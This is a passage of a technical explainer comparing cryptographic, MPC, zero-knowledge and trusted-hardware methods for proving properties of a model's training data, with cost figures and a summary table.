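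### Fixing the data with a commitment

A commitment is a short value that the trainer computes from its dataset and a random number. It reveals nothing about the data, but the trainer cannot later present a different dataset that gives the same value. A company that commits to its X-rays before training cannot substitute a balanced set when a regulator inspects the data.

The commitment does not show what the company did with those X-rays. The company could commit to a balanced set, train on a different set in which 10% of patients are female, and then commit to the resulting model. Both commitments would be valid, and a property check on the committed data would pass.

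Arc, Lycklama and colleagues' auditing system, connects the two. Each data owner commits to its data and secret-shares it among a group of servers, which check that the shares match the commitment. The servers train the model by MPC and commit to it while it is still in shares. They then jointly sign a list of all the commitments. The list also covers the random numbers used in training, because a trainer who can choose the order of the records can influence the model. The data owners also sign the list, which completes the training receipt. When the model later makes a prediction for a client, Arc extends the receipt with commitments to the client's input and the answer.

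An audit may come long afterwards. The client presents the receipt, and the owners of the data and the model share both again with a group of servers. These servers check everything against the receipt and compute a function from an approved list. For example, Lycklama and colleagues implemented functions that find the training records that most influenced a prediction, or test whether similar people would get the same answer. A function that counts the women in the data would be much simpler.

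For a property attestation, this has two advantages over keeping the original shares. The servers can delete their shares after training, so nobody can steal or combine them years later. A regulator can also ask about a property that nobody thought of during training. But the data owners have to keep their data for as long as an audit is possible.

Arc allows for parties that deviate from the protocol in any way, so it does not need semi-honest servers. But the data owners still depend on at least one server in each MPC phase being honest, and some of the faster protocols need an honest majority.

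### Checking shares against a commitment

The difficult step is checking that secret shares match a commitment. The servers could compute an ordinary hash, such as SHA-3, on the shares and compare the results, but hash functions consist largely of operations that are slow in MPC. Pedersen commitments avoid most of this work because anyone can add them together, so the servers only need to check one random combination of the values. However, the parties must store a separate commitment for every number in the dataset. Cerebro, an earlier system, took this approach and let an auditor run computations on the data after training, but only on one party's dataset at a time.

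Arc adapts HOLMES's random-point test for comparing two copies of a dataset. It treats the numbers in the dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial and commits to the polynomial with one short value, which may be years old by the time of an audit. To check new shares against this commitment, the servers evaluate the polynomial at a random point and add a random mask, using only additions and multiplications by public constants. The data owner then proves that the committed polynomial, with the mask added, has the same value at that point.

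The table gives the time for secure training with three semi-honest servers on a fast network, and the time each kind of commitment adds.

| Model and data | Secure training | Added by Arc | Added by SHA-3 | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, census records | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s | 570 s |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 h | 22 h |
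| AlexNet variant, CIFAR-10 photographs | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h | 8 days |
| BERT language model, 2,500 texts | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc adds an overhead of about 4% for the smallest model and about 0.1% for the largest, on top of secure training, which takes 5.4 days for BERT. A company can instead train normally and use Arc only for later audits, but it then needs a proof of training in place of the servers' signature, because no independent party took part in the training.

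### One prover instead of two servers

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the company supply this evidence alone. It commits to the dataset D and the model M, then proves that

M = Train(D),

where Train is a public procedure that fixes the network architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate and so on. The proof reveals neither D nor M. A second proof shows that at least 42% of the patients in D are female, for example. Because both proofs refer to the same commitment, they cover the same records, just as the 2024 scheme uses the same shares for the check and the training.

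The data never leave the prover, so there are no servers to collude. The proof is reliable even if the prover is malicious, because a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing verification.

The sumcheck protocol, a common building block, shows how this works. Say the prover has committed to the attribute bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and claims they add up to 3. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

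1. The prover pairs the first half of the list with the second, which gives (1, 1) and (0, 1). For each pair it takes the straight line that has the first value at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. The lines are 1 and X, and the prover sends their sum, 1 + X.
2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random X, say 5. At X = 5 the two lines have the values 1 and 5, so the prover now has to show that a list of two numbers adds up to 6.
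3. The line through 1 and 5 is 1 + 4X. The verifier checks that 1 + 5 = 6 and picks another random X, say 3, which gives 13.
4. The prover opens its commitment at the point (5, 3), and the verifier checks that the result is 13.

If the prover claims a total of 4, it must send a false line in the first round, such as 1 + 2X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. At X = 5 this line gives 11, but the remaining two numbers add up to 6. The prover must then send a false line in every later round, and the last number will not match the commitment unless the verifier happens to pick a point where the true and false lines cross, which practically never happens with a large prime. A list of a million bits takes only 20 rounds. In this simple form, the first line reveals how many women are in the first half of the list, so a zero-knowledge version hides the lines with random masks.

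Each entry of a matrix product is also a sum, so the same protocol covers most of the arithmetic in a neural network. For functions such as softmax, the prover shows that every pair of input and output values appears in a public table of correct pairs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why this is still slow. The arithmetic uses whole numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate result. Proving one step of adapter training for a model with seven billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

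### The cost of proving training

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) builds a proof for logistic regression. It uses sumchecks and similar techniques for additions and multiplications, and "MPC-in-the-head" for truncation. In the latter, the prover plays all the parties of an MPC protocol and commits to what each one would have seen. The verifier picks some of these imaginary parties at random and checks that they followed the protocol. The parties have no separate interests, so secrecy requires only that the verifier sees few enough of them.

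The test dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 values each. Ordinary training took about a second. Checking the data took the prover 3,690 seconds, and proving the training took another 518. The proof therefore took about 4,200 times as long as the training, excluding preparation that does not depend on the data. The verifier needed less than half a minute. The data checks do not depend on the model, so the prover can reuse them for another model or for proofs about the dataset's properties.

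Kaizen, from 2024, proves complete gradient-descent steps for deep networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prover took 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image network with about ten million weights. At that rate, a thousand steps would take ten days to prove, although the verifier needed only 0.13 seconds. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that another system, zkDL, takes less than a second per step for a network with ten million weights. The two systems' times per step are hard to compare because an image network like VGG-11 uses each weight many times per image.

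*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model was trained on committed data using XGBoost, a widely used method for tabular data such as credit records. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The prover shows that every split in a finished tree is the best one available for the committed data, without having to repeat the search that produced the tree. It can do this for many trees in parallel. Proofs for 100 trees took 19 to 53 minutes on a fast local network and transferred 52 to 154 gigabytes, depending on the dataset.

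The proof covers the full statement that the committed model is the output of XGBoost on the committed data. It required changing XGBoost to fixed-point arithmetic, because floating-point results can differ between machines, which would leave no single correct result to prove. The new version's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. The 2024 scheme produces a second model that may differ from the prover's original. A company that trains in fixed-point arithmetic from the start avoids this problem and can prove where the model it sells came from.

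Melissaris and colleagues also found that provers could cheat in earlier proofs by using numbers that wrap around. To prove that 10 divided by 3 is 3, for example, a prover can show that 10 = 3 · 3 + 1, with a remainder below 3. But modulo 997, it could also claim that the answer is 335, because 335 · 3 + 2 = 1,007, which equals 10 modulo 997. Their proof therefore checks that the answer is small enough that the calculation doesn't wrap around. Without such checks, a prover could present a poor split as the best one.

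ZKBoost's proof is interactive, so the prover has to repeat the whole exchange for each new verifier. Many other proofs, including Kaizen's, are files that any number of verifiers can check.

For language models, researchers have so far concentrated on adapters. Xia and colleagues report that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, 150 steps would take 5 to 10 hours. Secure training of an adapter on two servers took 2.5 hours for 150 steps, but the model was about 8 to 37 times smaller. The servers exchanged 3.9 terabytes. This comparison is rough because the steps may not cover the same amount of text.

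Both methods are slow, since secure training of small networks in 2024 was also hundreds of times slower than ordinary training. But a zero-knowledge proof does not require the verifier to trust anyone. The prover also has the weights from every step and can, in principle, prove many steps at the same time, while servers that train on shares have to finish one step before they start the next. Proving steps in parallel does not reduce the total amount of computing, though. If proving takes a thousand times as much computing as training, a developer that spent $10 million on computing to train a model would have to spend about $10 billion to prove the training.

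### What a proof of training leaves open

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier has to know the training procedure to check a proof of training, even though the procedure is often a trade secret. The procedure also has to prevent the prover from choosing the initial weights, as in the 2024 scheme.

Some proofs of training also check rules about the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer exceeds a quota or uses a record that is not on an approved list. A similar rule could require a certain share of female patients, and one proof would then cover both that property and the training.

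False labels remain a problem, because the proof starts from whatever the prover committed to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy, an "oracle" that guarantees which source a program took its data from. The source could be a hospital's database, but the oracle does not guarantee that the hospital recorded the patients' sex correctly.

### Testing the finished model instead

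Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving every update by proving something else. Their zkLLMPoT is called a proof of training, but the statement it proves is

v = L(f_θ(S)).

Here θ is the committed weights, f_θ(S) is the model's output on a set of texts S, and L is a measure such as the average loss. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to those texts. The proof covers one forward pass, and the resources it requires do not depend on how long the training took.

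The estimated proving time for a text of 512 tokens is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of measurements for the separate operations, not timings of a complete proof. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but this is done only once per model.

The statement proved in zkLLMPoT does not include the training data, so a model trained on data with 10% women and one trained on data with 50% can both pass. zkLLMPoT therefore cannot replace secure training in a property attestation. An auditor could still use it to compare the model's loss on texts about women with its loss on texts about men. A regulator who cares mainly about results may find this comparison more useful than the make-up of the data.

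### Hardware that signs a report

Trusted hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so the rest of the machine cannot read or change the program's memory. In remote attestation, the processor signs the program's fingerprint together with any values the program adds, so a verifier can tell which program produced those values.

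Laminator was the first system to use trusted hardware for property attestation. It works with classifiers and runs everything inside an Intel processor's enclave, which is too small and slow for language models. PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues published in January 2026, instead uses a whole virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, along with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that can sign reports about itself.

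For a property attestation, PAL\*M would produce two reports. The first contains hashes of the dataset and of the distribution that the program computed from it. The second contains hashes of the dataset, the training settings and the finished model. If the dataset hash is the same in both, the verifier knows that the model came from data with that distribution. The prover keeps the data and the model, and any number of verifiers can check the signatures on the reports.

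Large datasets make this harder because they stay on an ordinary disk, where the prover could change a record between the hashing and the training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the program reads it. Training software reads records in random order, which would change the result of an ordinary hash, so PAL\*M turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime. For example, with the prime 997 and the numbers 12, 50 and 7, the product is 4,200, which is 212 modulo 997, whatever the order. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so the prover cannot answer a request for one record with another.

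The overhead is small compared with that of any cryptographic method. Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on a collection of books took 6.7 hours. The hashes and signatures added about three seconds when the dataset fit in protected memory and 24 minutes (6%) when it stayed on disk. Fine-tuning models with four to eight billion weights took at most about 2% longer.

Computing the distribution of an attribute over 74 million records slowed down more. With the data on disk, it took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer, because hashing a record takes almost as long as analysing it. But a company only has to do this once per dataset. All these figures compare PAL\*M with the same protected machine without attestation, so they exclude any overhead from the protection itself.

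PAL\*M, which Duddu also co-wrote, describes the 2024 scheme as not scalable because every attestation requires a new exchange with the verifier.

### Trusting the chip

The verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to design the chips correctly, protect the signing keys and supply honest reference values. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but they assumed the hardware was secure. They exclude physical attacks, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory. They also exclude side channels, indirect traces such as timing that can reveal secrets, although they cite several studies in which attackers used side channels to obtain keys. A prover who extracted a signing key could sign a report about training that never took place, and the verifier could not tell it from a real one.

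Physical attacks matter more here than in many other uses of trusted hardware. A company that rents a protected machine from a cloud provider wants protection from the provider, who usually has little reason to attack a customer. In an attestation, the prover has a reason to cheat and may have the machine in its own building for months. The verifier could insist on a machine in an independent data centre, but would then have to trust the operator not to help the prover. This is similar to trusting one of the two servers in the 2024 scheme, except that the operator would have to break into the hardware to cheat, while a server only has to change one number.

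### Recording every update and replaying a few

Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses, from September 2026, relies on signed records of each update rather than special hardware or a proof of every calculation. A program on the trainer's machine writes these records during training. Each contains a hash of the batch of data and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after the update. The fingerprints after one update must match those before the next, so the trainer cannot insert an extra update between two records. The program also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data lead to the recorded weights.

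The program fingerprints a weight matrix by multiplying it by a few fixed random vectors and hashing the result. This is quick enough to do at every step. A change to the weights that leaves the fingerprint unchanged must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect during a replay.

If the trainer falsifies k updates and each has a 1% chance of being replayed, the trainer escapes detection with a probability of about 0.99^k, which is 37% for 100 updates and 0.7% for 500. These spot checks suit distributional properties well, because a trainer who declares 50% women and uses 10% has to falsify a large part of the training. For a model with two billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory.

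The weak point is the program that keeps the records, because it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, copy its code or modify it unnoticed. They protect it with obfuscation, which makes the code very hard to understand. A company with good engineers and plenty of time might still get past the obfuscation and write any records it liked. Running the program inside a zero-knowledge proof system would remove the need to assume otherwise, but Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation because it is faster.

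Training Witnesses lets a verifier who has a particular record find out whether the trainer used it, which helps to detect test questions in the training data. However, the verifier cannot answer the regulator's question about what share of the patients were female without seeing the data. Somebody would have to add a property check and show that it covers the same batches as the signed records. This would be slow if the servers had to recompute ordinary hashes on secret shares, as the SHA-3 times in Arc's tests show.

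### Comparing the options

The table compares these methods with secure training on the four requirements that Duddu and colleagues set in 2024.

| Method | Confidentiality | Effectiveness | Robustness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure training on two servers | Fails if the servers collude | Exact | Fails if one server deviates | 18–35 minutes and 229–1,438 GB for small networks in 2024 |
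| Commitment alone | Data stay hidden | Exact for the committed data | Prover can train on other data | Very cheap |
| Arc with training by MPC | Fails if all servers collude | Exact | Needs an honest server, or an honest majority | Secure training plus 0.1–4% |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Data stay with the prover | Exact | Rests on cryptography | About 1,000–4,000 times ordinary training |
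| zkLLMPoT | Data and weights stay with the prover | Does not test the data | Rests on cryptography | About two minutes for 13 billion weights |
| PAL\*M | Data stay with the prover | Exact | Fails if the prover breaks the hardware | Up to 6% extra for training |
| Training Witnesses | Data can stay with the trainer | Finds single records, not shares | Fails if the trainer forges the recording program | Up to 19% extra for training |

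Secure training is hard to recommend for a company that owns all its training data. PAL\*M is far faster and covers the company's own model, provided the verifier accepts trusted hardware. A verifier who does not want to trust a chip maker can use a zero-knowledge proof instead, which takes about as long as secure training but doesn't require anyone to hand over data.

Secure training remains the natural choice when several owners have to pool their data without showing it to each other. Lycklama and colleagues give the example of banks that want to train a joint model of creditworthiness on their customers' records. A bank can prove facts about its own customers, but no bank could produce a zero-knowledge proof of the joint training, because the prover has to know all the data. The banks could send their records to a protected machine, but they would all have to trust the chip maker and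 whoever runs the machine.

With MPC, each bank can run one of the servers. If the protocol keeps the data secret as long as one server is honest, each bank has to trust only its own server. The banks need secure training anyway to protect their customers, so an attestation adds only the property check, which takes seconds, and Arc's receipts, which take perhaps a few minutes.
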